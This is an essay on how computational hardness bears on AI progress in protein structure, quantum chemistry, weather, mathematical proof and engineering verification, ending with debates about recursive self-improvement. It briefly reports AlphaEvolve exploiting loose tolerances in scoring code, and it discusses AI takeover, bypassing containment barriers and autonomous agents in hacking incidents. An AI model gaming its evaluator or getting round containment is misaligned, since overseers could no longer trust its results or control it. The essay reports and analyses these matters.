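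Memorization is only part of the explanation. These models turn random noise into a structure, and Hasyim repeatedly altered the noise in Boltz-2 to find structures that the model rarely produces. The shape changes he found were physically reasonable, but the model gave too much weight to shapes close to those in its training data.

Cells carry out all these changes quickly, so the failures are not evidence that the underlying problems are computationally intractable. A more likely explanation is a shortage of data, since laboratories have mostly measured each protein in its most stable shape.

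### Exact and approximate quantum chemistry

The behaviour of electrons determines how strongly atoms bond, what colour a material is and how well it conducts electricity. The Schrödinger equation describes this behaviour, but its exact solution assigns a number to every joint arrangement of the electrons. If each electron can be at any point on a grid with ten points in each direction, n electrons have 10³ⁿ arrangements. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons between them, which gives 10⁸⁴ arrangements, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

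Chemists can reduce this number by allowing each electron only a short list of states called orbitals. Propane, a molecule of 11 atoms, has 26 electrons, 13 of each spin. With 23 orbitals, there are 1,144,066 ways to place the electrons of each spin, or about 1.3 trillion combinations in total. Researchers at Fujitsu carried out the calculation with all of these combinations in 2024. Each further electron that brings its own orbital multiplies the number of combinations by about four, so a thousand times more computing power allows only about five more electrons. The result is exact only for the chosen orbitals, and 23 are too few to describe propane accurately.

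Even quantum computers may not be able to efficiently estimate the lowest energy of every quantum system. The class QMA, a quantum counterpart of NP, contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof, in the form of a quantum state, that a quantum computer can check in polynomial time. In 1999 Alexei Kitaev proved that estimating the lowest energy of a general quantum system is QMA-complete. In 2021 Bryan O'Gorman and colleagues proved the same for electrons in molecules with a given list of orbitals. QMA includes NP and lies inside PSPACE, so these problems are at least as hard as the NP-complete ones but no harder than deciding quantified Boolean formulas.

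As with proteins, the proofs use instances built to encode a computation, and ordinary molecules may be much easier. If a molecule's lowest-energy state were extremely hard to find, the molecule itself might take a very long time to settle into it. In 2023 Garnet Chan and colleagues looked for evidence that quantum computers would have an exponential advantage in finding the lowest energies of typical molecules, and did not find it.

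Most chemists use approximations that take polynomial time. The most popular is density functional theory (DFT), whose running time usually grows as n³. It replaces the joint arrangement of the electrons with their density at each point in space, and puts the difficult interactions into one term, the functional. An exact functional exists, but in 2009 Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved that an efficient way to compute it would make every problem in QMA easy, so DFT programs have to approximate it. A more accurate method, CCSD(T), starts with one main arrangement of the electrons and adds corrections, but its running time grows as n⁷. A millionfold increase in computing power lets it handle a system only about seven times larger, compared with 100 times for DFT.

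Polynomial-time calculations can also become impractical. If an n³ calculation takes one minute for 100 electrons, it takes about two years for 10,000. An n⁴ calculation that takes 100 minutes for 100 electrons would take about 19,000 years for 10,000.

Some errors remain even when the calculation is feasible. Simple forms of DFT can underestimate the band gap, which determines the colour of an LED, by a factor of two or more. In 2006 Mark van Schilfgaarde, Takao Kotani and Sergey Faleev published results from a method that needs much more computation, and it still missed the band gap by about 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide. CCSD(T) fails when several arrangements of the electrons are equally important, as often happens when a bond is breaking or a molecule contains several metal atoms. At room temperature, an error of only 1.4 kilocalories per mole in a reaction's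 energy barrier changes its predicted speed tenfold.

Machine learning has improved both speed and accuracy. In 2025 Meta and its partners released Open Molecules 2025, a set of more than 100 million DFT calculations. Models trained on it can predict a molecule's energy thousands of times faster than DFT, which makes longer simulations and wider searches practical, but they also reproduce DFT's errors. That year Microsoft researchers introduced Skala, a neural network that replaces the approximate functional. They trained it on results from more accurate methods, and its average error was about one kilocalorie per mole when predicting the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms. Training data of this quality is scarce for molecules on which CCSD(T) itself fails, so learned functionals have the least data for the molecules where chemists most need help.

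### Weather and missing information

Computers forecast the weather by dividing the atmosphere into boxes and calculating how each affects its neighbours over a few minutes, then repeating this until they reach the day being forecast. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the starting data grow exponentially. An error that starts at size e and doubles every d days reaches size E after d × log₂(E/e) days. If E is the largest error a useful forecast can have, the only way to forecast further ahead is to make e smaller.

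In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that measuring the current state of the atmosphere ten times more precisely would extend useful forecasts by up to five days. At that rate, each added day requires data about 1.6 times as precise.

The forecaster lacks information, although this resembles the rule for brute-force search, in which each added variable multiplies the compute needed by a constant factor. With perfect starting data, a computer could extend a forecast by a day by simulating one more day and keeping slightly more digits in each number, so the work would grow only polynomially with the length of the forecast. No amount of compute can supply digits that nobody measured. By contrast, a computer evaluating a quantified Boolean formula has all the information it needs from the start but may still take exponentially long to find the answer.

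There may also be a limit that better measurements cannot remove. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors grow faster in small air movements than in large ones, and then spread to the larger ones. Each time forecasters halve the size of the smallest movement they can measure, they therefore extend the forecast by less than the time before. In a standard model of turbulence, each gain is 0.63 times the previous one. If the first halving adds one day, infinitely many would add only 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + …, or about 2.7 days. Zhang and his colleagues put the limit for everyday weather at about two weeks.

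AI weather models need much less computing power to produce a forecast than physics-based models do, and their forecasts are somewhat more accurate. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, published in 2023, on 39 years of reconstructed weather data. It produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single AI chip, and was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast on 90 per cent of about 1,400 measures. GenCast, a 2024 model from the same company, produces many possible forecasts to show how likely each outcome is. It was more accurate than the best physics-based system of that kind on 97 per cent of measures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own AI model alongside its physics-based one in February 2025. The centre reported that the AI model was up to 20 per cent more accurate on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per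 forecast.

All these AI models still depend on physics-based models, which combine observations into the starting data for each forecast and produced the reconstructions of past weather used for training. The AI models also have coarser grids than the best physics-based models and tend to underestimate the strongest winds in storms.

A 2025 experiment by Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim challenges the two-week limit. They adjusted GraphCast's starting data to fit its forecasts to the weather that followed. This reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average, and the forecasts remained useful beyond 30 days. The adjustments required knowing the later weather, so the method cannot be used to forecast. The result also may not show that the real atmosphere is predictable for that long, because AI models may be less chaotic than the atmosphere. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found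 that Pangu-Weather, another AI model, failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors.

### Wolfram's argument about shortcuts

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram argues that AI can never fully solve science because many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no one can predict their behavior with much less computation than the systems themselves carry out. He regards every natural process as a computation and believes that most processes that are not obviously simple are equally sophisticated, so neither people nor AI have a general shortcut for predicting them. He adds that every irreducible system has "pockets" of reducibility, aspects that can be predicted with little work, and that science has mostly studied these.

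Wolfram tested this with cellular automata, rows of cells that change colour step by step according to a fixed rule. He trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of one automaton, then used it to predict how new examples would continue. It did well where the pattern was simple but got the details wrong where the pattern was complicated. Another network gave similar results for the paths of three bodies moving under each other's gravity. These experiments are consistent with irreducibility but weak evidence for it, since a small network's failure to find a shortcut does not show that none exists.

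Complexity theory supports a limited version of the claim. The time hierarchy theorem implies that some computations have no shortcut that saves much time on every input. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that predicting Rule 110, one of the simplest cellular automata, is P-complete. If many processors working together could always predict it much faster than simulating it step by step, they could do the same for every problem in P. But a computer can simulate n steps of Rule 110 on n cells with about n² operations, so a process can be irreducible and still be easy to simulate. For PSPACE-hard problems, by contrast, even the best method may take exponential time.

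Protein folding turned out to have a large pocket of reducibility. A direct simulation moves the atoms in steps of about two femtoseconds, so a protein that folds in a millisecond takes 500 billion steps. AlphaFold predicts the final shape of most natural proteins without simulating those steps. Wolfram suspects that this works partly because biologists mainly care whether the overall shape is right, and he gives examples of complicated proteins that AlphaFold predicts much less accurately. Even so, biologists could not have used Wolfram's argument to predict that there was a shortcut to the shape.

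The shortcut in weather forecasting is smaller. GraphCast advances six hours in one step, while the European Centre's main physics-based model takes about 48. Wolfram expected that a network could learn typical weather patterns but would fail on any question without a suitable pocket of reducibility, and he gave "will it rain tomorrow?" as a possible example. AI models now do well at many such forecasts, and their main limit at longer range is the growth of errors in the starting data. Wolfram treats this sensitivity to starting conditions as separate from irreducibility.

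Quantum chemistry raises a different difficulty, because simulating a system can take far more work than the system itself seems to do. On an ordinary computer, every known method for simulating a general group of interacting electrons takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of electrons, even to simulate a short period. A quantum computer could do it in polynomial time. Wolfram's claim that natural processes and computers are equally sophisticated is about what they can compute, and doesn't cover this difference in speed.

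## Mathematical proof and engineering design

A single wrong step can invalidate a whole proof, whereas a slightly wrong temperature forecast can still be useful. Mathematicians need exact answers, and so do engineers who must guarantee that a chip or a railway signal never fails. In the worst case, their problems are intractable or unsolvable. Yet within fourteen months, AI systems went from solving almost none of the problems on one of the hardest mathematics tests to solving nearly all of them.

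### The complexity of finding a proof

In 1936 Church and Turing independently proved that no algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. One way to show this uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program eventually stops, which no algorithm can do for every program. A mathematician can write "this program eventually stops" as a statement about whole numbers. If the program stops, a record of its run proves the statement, and if it never stops, the statement is false and sound axioms cannot prove it. An algorithm that decided provability would therefore also solve the halting problem.

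A computer can quickly check a fully written-out proof, so it can search for one by checking every possible text in order of length. It will eventually find a proof if one exists, and otherwise it will search forever. If every provable statement of n symbols had a proof of at most 2 to the power of 2ⁿ symbols, the computer could stop at that length, and any statement still without a proof would be unprovable. This would again solve the halting problem. The same argument works for any limit that a computer can calculate, so some short statements have only enormously long proofs.

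Deciding whether a mathematical statement has a proof becomes solvable if the proof can have at most m symbols, and this limited problem is NP-complete. It belongs to NP because a computer can check a proposed proof quickly. It is NP-hard because the statement "some values make this logical formula true" has a short proof whenever it is correct, namely the values themselves. Gödel asked the mathematician John von Neumann about this problem in a letter in 1956, fifteen years before Cook published his theorem. Gödel wrote that if a machine could solve it in only about m or m² steps, the machine could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions.

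### State explosion

Engineers often write specifications in temporal logic, which describes what may happen over time, as in "every request is eventually granted". Model checking is the problem of deciding whether every possible run of a system meets its specification. In 1985 A. Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke proved that model checking is PSPACE-complete for linear temporal logic, a standard specification language. The usual algorithm takes time proportional to the number of states multiplied by an exponential function of the specification's length. Most specifications are short, so the number of states causes most of the difficulty.

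Suppose a factory has several pumps, each with its own controller, and the power supply fails if more than two pumps run at once. Three pumps have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states, and only the state with all three on breaks the rule. An engineer can start with every pump off and trace by hand which of the eight states the controllers can reach. Forty pumps have about 1.1 trillion states, and 100 pumps have about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Each added pump makes the description of the factory only a little longer but doubles the number of states, a problem engineers call state explosion.

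### FrontierMath and the hardness results

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original problems by mathematicians, and Tier 4 contains its research-level problems. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later solved 13 per cent in one run and 17 per cent over two runs. GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 38 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98.

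The first and last scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors that affected 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 to 43 problems, so earlier models may have lost marks for correct answers. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems in use when Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 Pro. The model scored 25 per cent on those 28 problems and 55 per cent on the ones Epoch AI had held back, so there is no sign that the access inflated its score.

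The rise is consistent with the hardness results, because they concern all statements, while a benchmark contains only statements that someone has chosen. Whoever wrote each FrontierMath problem already knew the answer, so each had a solution that a person could find and write down. Important open problems can have short solutions too. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be one unit apart. The proof was 18 pages, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). A later version in the proof language Lean took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the 18-page proof could cite.

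Even 18 pages are far too long for brute force. At 3,000 characters a page and 100 possible characters, there are 10¹⁰⁸⁰⁰⁰ texts of that length. The model must therefore have used the structure of the problem and what mathematicians already knew. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change that everyone had missed. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten AI-generated results in mathematics and computer science. Experts told *Scientific American* that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

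A proof can also replace an endless series of separate checks. The 16 subsets of the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7, including the empty one, all have different sums. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have the same property, but their largest number is 8 instead of 7. In 1931 Paul Erdős, then 18, conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, some set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ. The obvious way to check a single set takes twice as long with each added number, and checking sets one at a time could never settle the claim for every fraction. Astra's proof constructs the sets from a sequence of matrices and so covers every fraction at once.

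Some of the problems that remain unsolved may have only very long proofs. Others, as Adamczewski and Bloom point out, may be independent of Lean's axioms, which means they can be neither proved nor disproved from them.

### What spending buys on open problems

FrontierMath Erdős is a set of 68 conjectures that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose from 652 open problems for their difficulty and interest. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

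Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets. Across all attempts it solved five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000. Eleven times the spending bought two and a half times as many solutions. This is only a rough measure of returns, because part of the money went on solving problems 74 and 126 again. Astra's price was not yet public, so the software recorded its spending at about half the real rate. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the costs and left problem 1 out of the official score because its solution in the benchmark run had cost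 $405.

Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems, between two and five at each, and none succeeded. It solved two problems every time and most of them never, whereas its successes would have been scattered if the problems were about equally hard. This suggests that the amount of computing needed for a solution varies enormously from one problem to another. A few more attempts are unlikely to solve a problem that needs a thousand times as much computing or an idea the model cannot find.

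Counting only successful attempts makes AI mathematics look far cheaper than it is. The cheapest solutions to the five problems together cost about $1,600, less than 1 per cent of what Epoch AI spent. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the tokens needed to find its ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000, but this also understates the cost if it leaves out failed attempts.

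Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a single OpenAI release. Using a newer model seems to have achieved more than spending an extra $200,000 on Astra, though OpenAI has not said how much it spent on the problems its model failed to solve.

### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published that release on 6 October 2026. It contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems or groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and claimed success on about 9 per cent. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results followed one fixed procedure and that each took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking on average. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI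 solving problems* reports that the same model had needed 88 hours for its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and 17 more to formalize and verify it.

Computers have checked only a minority of the results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports formal proofs for 127 of the 372 problems, or about a third. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) puts the share at about 42 per cent, perhaps because it counts main results instead of problems. As with the refutation of ETH, people must also confirm that the formal statements match the claims.

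The first errors were found within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had a Lean proof (thezvi, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He mainly worries about the manuscripts without Lean proofs (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026).

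People check proofs slowly because many manuscripts are over 100 pages long and some are badly written. One mathematician found a paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away as a journal editor, according to ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Experts may need months to check a proof that a computer could check in polynomial time if someone formalized it.

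### Searching for designs and algorithms

Solutions to many engineering problems are easy to test for quality. A programmer can time a piece of code, and a simulator can measure how well a schedule uses a group of machines. In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, which combines a language model with such a test. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a function that runs and scores candidate programs. The model takes some of the best programs so far and generates changes to them. The evaluator scores the new versions, and the system keeps the good ones for later rounds.

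| Domain | AlphaEvolve's result |
|---|---|
| Assigning jobs in Google's data centres | Recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity |
| A matrix routine used to train Gemini | 23 per cent faster, which shortened training by 1 per cent |
| A routine for attention, a basic operation in transformers | About 32 per cent faster |
| Multiplying 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers | 48 multiplications instead of 49 |
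| Fitting equal spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions | 593 spheres instead of 592 |

Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about three-quarters of them and beat it on about a fifth. The improvements were often small. For example, it packed 26 circles into a square so that their radii added up to 2.635, up from 2.634. Later in 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI released a similar system, ShinkaEvolve, which slightly improved on this packing after trying only about 150 programs. SATLUTION, the system that rewrites SAT solvers, works similarly.

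A fast evaluator lets the system try thousands of candidates, most of them bad, without anyone reading them, while a slow one limits the search. In September 2025 Ansh Nagda, Prabhakar Raghavan and Abhradeep Thakurta used AlphaEvolve to find mathematical structures that take exponential time to check. They also used it to speed up the checker, in some cases about 10,000-fold. Because the checking time grows exponentially with the size of the structure, even that speedup allows only slightly larger structures.

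A flawed evaluator can also reward invalid solutions. When Terence Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in 2025, it sometimes exploited flaws in the scoring code, such as numerical tolerances that were too loose. An evaluator may also miss correct solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Epoch AI removed two problems from another of its benchmarks because the checking programs could not reliably recognize correct answers. They add that most open problems in mathematics require a proof of a general statement, so there is no object for a program to score. Lean can check a finished proof but gives little indication of how close a failed attempt came to succeeding.

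### Constant factors or better exponents

Most of AlphaEvolve's gains are constant factors. A program that runs 32 per cent faster has been shown to do so only at the input sizes the evaluator tests, and a search that measures only running times cannot directly reward slower growth in running time at larger sizes. Establishing a growth rate requires a proof that covers every input size.

The method for 4 × 4 matrices is an exception because it can also multiply large matrices, by dividing each one into 16 blocks and then dividing each block again. Each time the size grows fourfold, the number of multiplications grows 48-fold instead of 49-fold. This lowers the exponent from log 49 / log 4, or about 2.807, to log 48 / log 4, or about 2.792. For matrices with 4,096 (4⁶) rows and columns, it reduces the number of multiplications by 1 − (48/49)⁶, or about 12 per cent.

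One of OpenAI's manuscripts claims a much larger improvement in the exponent, lowering the upper bound for matrix multiplication from about n^2.37 steps to about n^2.25, according to thezvi. For n = 10,000, that is a factor of about three, ignoring constant factors. Large constant factors had long made the record-holding methods useless in practice, and no one has yet found a matrix size at which the new method is faster. Another manuscript makes a similar claim about multiplying whole numbers, also without practical benefit so far.

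AI systems have therefore improved exponents as well as constants, including for 3-SAT and the attack on HAWK. None of these results gives a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard or PSPACE-hard problem. The October release also claims a hardness result, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. If correct, the proof would show that, for many optimization problems, even finding a better approximation than existing algorithms guarantee is NP-hard.

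### How engineers verify large systems

Engineers who cannot examine every state of a system can often group states together. If the 40 pumps and their controllers are identical, only the number of pumps running matters, not which ones. The 1.1 trillion states then reduce to 41, from no pumps running to all 40. This is an example of abstraction, which replaces a system with a simpler one that leaves out irrelevant details.

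An abstraction may also leave out too much, so engineers usually build one that allows everything the real system can do and perhaps more. If the abstract system never breaks the rule, neither does the real one. If the abstract system does break it, a program checks whether the real system could break it in the same way. If not, the program restores some of the missing detail and tries again. Clarke and colleagues published an automatic version of this method in 2000. Microsoft used a similar approach to check that Windows device drivers follow rules such as never releasing a lock twice. The method works well when the rule depends on only a small part of the program, but in the worst case the checker has to restore so much detail that the state explosion returns.

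Bounded model checking looks only for failures within a fixed number of steps. As with planning, an engineer can translate those steps into a formula for a SAT solver, and a polynomial limit on their number lowers the problem from PSPACE to NP. With a limit of 50 steps, the solver can find a fault within those steps but cannot rule out one at step 51. Engineers can also explore every state of a small version of the system. Amazon engineers who did this for a database design found a bug that took at least 35 steps to trigger. They reported in 2015 that the bug had not been caught in extensive design reviews, code reviews and testing.

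The most effective approach is often to design the system to be easy to verify. Suppose the factory has two physical keys, and a pump can run only while a key is in its lock. Then no more than two pumps can run at once, whatever their controllers do. To verify this, an engineer has to check that each pump stops when its key is removed and that no one can copy the keys. For 100 pumps, this takes about 100 simple checks instead of a search through 10³⁰ states.

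Linux lets users run small programs, in a format called eBPF, inside the operating system's core. Because the halting problem is unsolvable, Linux accepts an eBPF program only if a checker can confirm that it will finish and will not misuse memory. The checker examines at most a million instructions, so it rejects some programs that are safe. Programmers therefore have to write code that is easy to check as well as correct.

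In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, meets its specification. They had kept the kernel small and restricted when interrupts could occur, so that the proof had to cover fewer sequences of events. The proof was still about 200,000 lines long. Language models that can write Lean proofs of research mathematics for a few hundred dollars may make such projects much cheaper, but someone must still decide what the specification should require.

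Designers can choose an easy instance only while they can still change the design. An engineer who inherits 40 different pump controllers, with no keys and no record of how they interact, faces the general problem and may have to settle for a bounded check.

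## From hardness results to forecasts about AI

Several writers have used the hardness of particular problems to argue that there is a limit on what any AI could achieve. Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research lab in 2013, points out that "intelligence" has no technical definition, so nobody can prove a theorem about what a superintelligence could do. Computational hardness does have a technical definition, and a hardness result applies to every program, however clever. He argues that hard problems are common enough in everyday life that AI systems will run into them just as people do. He suggests that engineers who want to contain AI should build barriers out of such problems, as cryptographers do. He also thinks that fears of superintelligence, which have no comparable theory behind them, can't justify extreme measures such as banning whole branches of computing research.

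In a passage that Gwern quotes, Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, notes that theorists have proved that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers. He concludes that people who can push forward the boundary of such problems will, at least for now, never lack work.

Another version concerns AI research itself. In 1964 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine cleverer than any person would design still better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion". *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) quotes the passage and reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects such an explosion to start in 2027. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, first published in 2014, the novelist and futurist Ramez Naam objected that the interesting problems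 get much harder as they grow. Chemists can buy trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still difficult. Intel uses its own processors to design better ones, yet the time its processors take to double in performance has stayed roughly constant.

Together these arguments make a serious case. If the important problems in science and engineering get steeply harder as they grow, and designing better AI is one of them, then each improvement in an AI system or its compute lets the system solve only slightly larger problems. Greater intelligence would not remove this limit, because the theorems apply to every algorithm.

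### An AI that designs its successor

In his original essay, as Gwern quotes it, Naam supposed that designing an AI of ability n takes n² units of work. An AI twice as able as the team that built it could do twice the team's work, but that would only be enough to design an AI about 1.41 (√2) times as able as the team, or about 70 per cent as able as itself.

This calculation is inconsistent because it assumes that a team of ability 1 can design only an AI of ability 1, although the team has just designed one of ability 2. Naam's updated essay gives different figures, which follow if the amount of work a designer can do is based on what the team achieved. The team did 2² = 4 units of work to design an AI of ability 2, so a designer can do 4 units for each unit of its ability. The AI of ability 2 can then do 8 units and design one of ability √8, or about 2.83, which is 41 per cent better than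 itself. The next improvement is 19 per cent. Each improvement factor is the square root of the previous one, so ability approaches 4 without passing it.

The table extends this calculation to other assumptions about difficulty. In each column, a team of ability 1 designs the first AI, which has ability 2.

| | Difficulty n | Difficulty n² | Difficulty 2ⁿ | Difficulty n², building on the previous design |
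|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second AI | 4 | 2.83 | 3 | 3.46 |
| Third AI | 8 | 3.36 | 3.58 | 5.08 |
| Fourth AI | 16 | 3.67 | 3.84 | 6.80 |
| Upper limit | none | 4 | 4 | none |

Gwern objects that an AI would never need to design anything worse than itself, because it could copy itself. This also weakens the corrected version, in which each AI designs its successor from scratch, because real developers start from existing code, data and methods. If the AI of ability 2 starts with the 4 units of work already in its own design and adds 8, it reaches an ability of √12, or about 3.46. In the last column, ability keeps growing without limit, although the difficulty is still n².

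Gwern also objects that Naam holds compute fixed. If each AI instead designs its successor from scratch with twice the compute its own designer had, the AI of ability 2 can do 16 units of work and design one of ability 4. That AI can do 64 units and design one of ability 8. Ability doubles every generation, but only as long as compute keeps doubling, which requires more chips, power and money.

The columns for n² and 2ⁿ have the same upper limit, because 4² and 2⁴ are both 16. At such small values, it hardly matters whether the difficulty is polynomial or exponential. It is also unclear what n measures, since, as Adams remarked, intelligence has no technical definition. "Design an AI of ability n" has no defined instances or size, so no theorem can show that it takes n² steps. The novelist William Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, compares the question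 to Drake's equation for the number of alien civilizations, which multiplies several quantities that nobody knows precisely.

### Gwern's reconstruction of the argument

Gwern breaks the sceptical argument into steps, of which these five are the premises:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve belong to hard complexity classes.
2. Such tasks can be solved only at small sizes.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than other agents can.
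4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards have small long-term consequences.

He considers the argument valid but every one of these premises questionable or false.

The hardness proofs for planning, games, chip verification and quantum chemistry support the claim that many useful tasks belong to hard classes. But the proofs are about solving every instance of a task, while people mostly need to solve instances with some structure. Solvers handle engineering formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables, and most natural proteins fold reliably. Gwern adds that people can often change a task they can't solve, for example by painting lines on the floor for a warehouse robot that navigates badly. The claim is most accurate for instances without structure that a solver can use, such as random formulas near the threshold and the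 keys of a good cipher.

The claim about small sizes holds better for proofs than for good performance. If Jones's growth rates continue, training a network to play excellent Hex on a 19 × 19 board would take less compute than training Grok 4. If the work needed for proofs also keeps growing at its past rate, proving that opening in the centre wins on that board would take all the world's AI chips thousands of years.

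A millionfold increase in compute lets a brute-force search handle only about 20 more variables, which supports the claim that the best agent gains little. But that claim assumes that agents differ only in speed. On the same old computer, newer satisfiability solvers solved far more formulas than older ones, and the best recent language model solved most of the planning tasks that had defeated GPT-4.1. Better methods explain much of the difference between good and bad problem solvers, and complexity theory does not limit that difference at any particular size.

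Small gains can also bring large rewards when agents compete. Gwern calculates that the chess program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, would score about 94 per cent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882. If every game ended in a win or a loss, Komodo would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. In Jones's experiments, a player with twice as much compute as its opponent won two-thirds of its Hex games. The claim that more computing power brings little benefit is more plausible where existing solutions are already close to the best. For example, a delivery route within 0.05 per cent of the shortest can't be improved much.

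The reports on games, solvers and proteins contain little evidence about long-term consequences. Gwern argues that small advantages accumulate, as an extra 1 per cent a year does for an investor. He also notes that a human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's. He suspects that each added neuron brought diminishing returns, yet people, unlike cats, have transformed the planet. This shows that diminishing returns can still have enormous consequences, though people also had language and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge.

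AI systems can have large effects without surpassing people at any single task. It takes more than fifteen years to train a world-class Go player, while a company can copy a trained program to another computer immediately. Gwern therefore rejects the final step of the sceptical argument, that if each AI has only small consequences, all AIs together do too. Copies add little to a brute-force search, but they help more with ordinary work, which is mostly made up of many separate tasks.

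### Limits that people and machines share

If P differs from NP, the limit applies to every digital computer, and Aaronson, in a passage Gwern quotes, thinks it plausibly applies to human brains too. A mathematical problem that is intractable for every computer would therefore be intractable for mathematicians as well, unless brains can do something computers can't. This undermines Myhrvold's forecast more directly than Gwern's reply that chess and Go are hard in the relevant sense and programs already beat people at them. Nobody has solved either game, and proving a theorem is closer to solving a game than to playing it well. By 2026, however, AI systems had also proved results that mathematicians had been unable to prove.

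Aaronson adds that robots could take over the world without solving arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time, because they would only need heuristics that are imperfect but better than people's. The main weakness in Adams's argument is that a theorem about arbitrary instances does not show that an AI's plans require it to solve a hard one.

Barriers built from hard problems can be useful, but an attacker may be able to go around them. Strong encryption doesn't stop an AI agent that already has a valid password, for example. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency has obtained protected information without breaking the underlying mathematics, including intercepting computers in the post, exploiting software bugs, and obtaining keys through legal orders and theft. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions several high-profile hacking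 incidents involving autonomous AI agents in 2026.

Some practical problems may remain hard for any agent, however good its heuristics. In 2022 the complexity theorist Boaz Barak and his colleague Ben Edelman argued that the benefit of better information processing shrinks as a plan extends further into the future. In a chaotic system, uncertainty grows until even the best forecaster does hardly better than one who simply predicts the average. They concluded that an AI would have a smaller advantage in long-term strategy than in short, well-defined tasks. Their argument is about missing information more than computational hardness, and it depends on the time scale, because an agent that can revise its plan every day needs only short forecasts.

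### Forecasts of rapid scientific progress

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He lists five things that could limit even a very intelligent AI: the speed of the outside world, missing data, intrinsic complexity, constraints from people, and physical laws. On intrinsic complexity, he concedes that even an extremely powerful AI could generally predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than today's computers can. He expects AI to get around many of the other limits over time, for example by learning from cells in a dish what once required live animals.

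Amodei argues that a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, have driven much of the progress in biology, and that the same researchers often made several of them. This is evidence that talent matters, but it doesn't show how many such discoveries remain or how much faster laboratories could test them. No theorem supports or rules out a tenfold acceleration.

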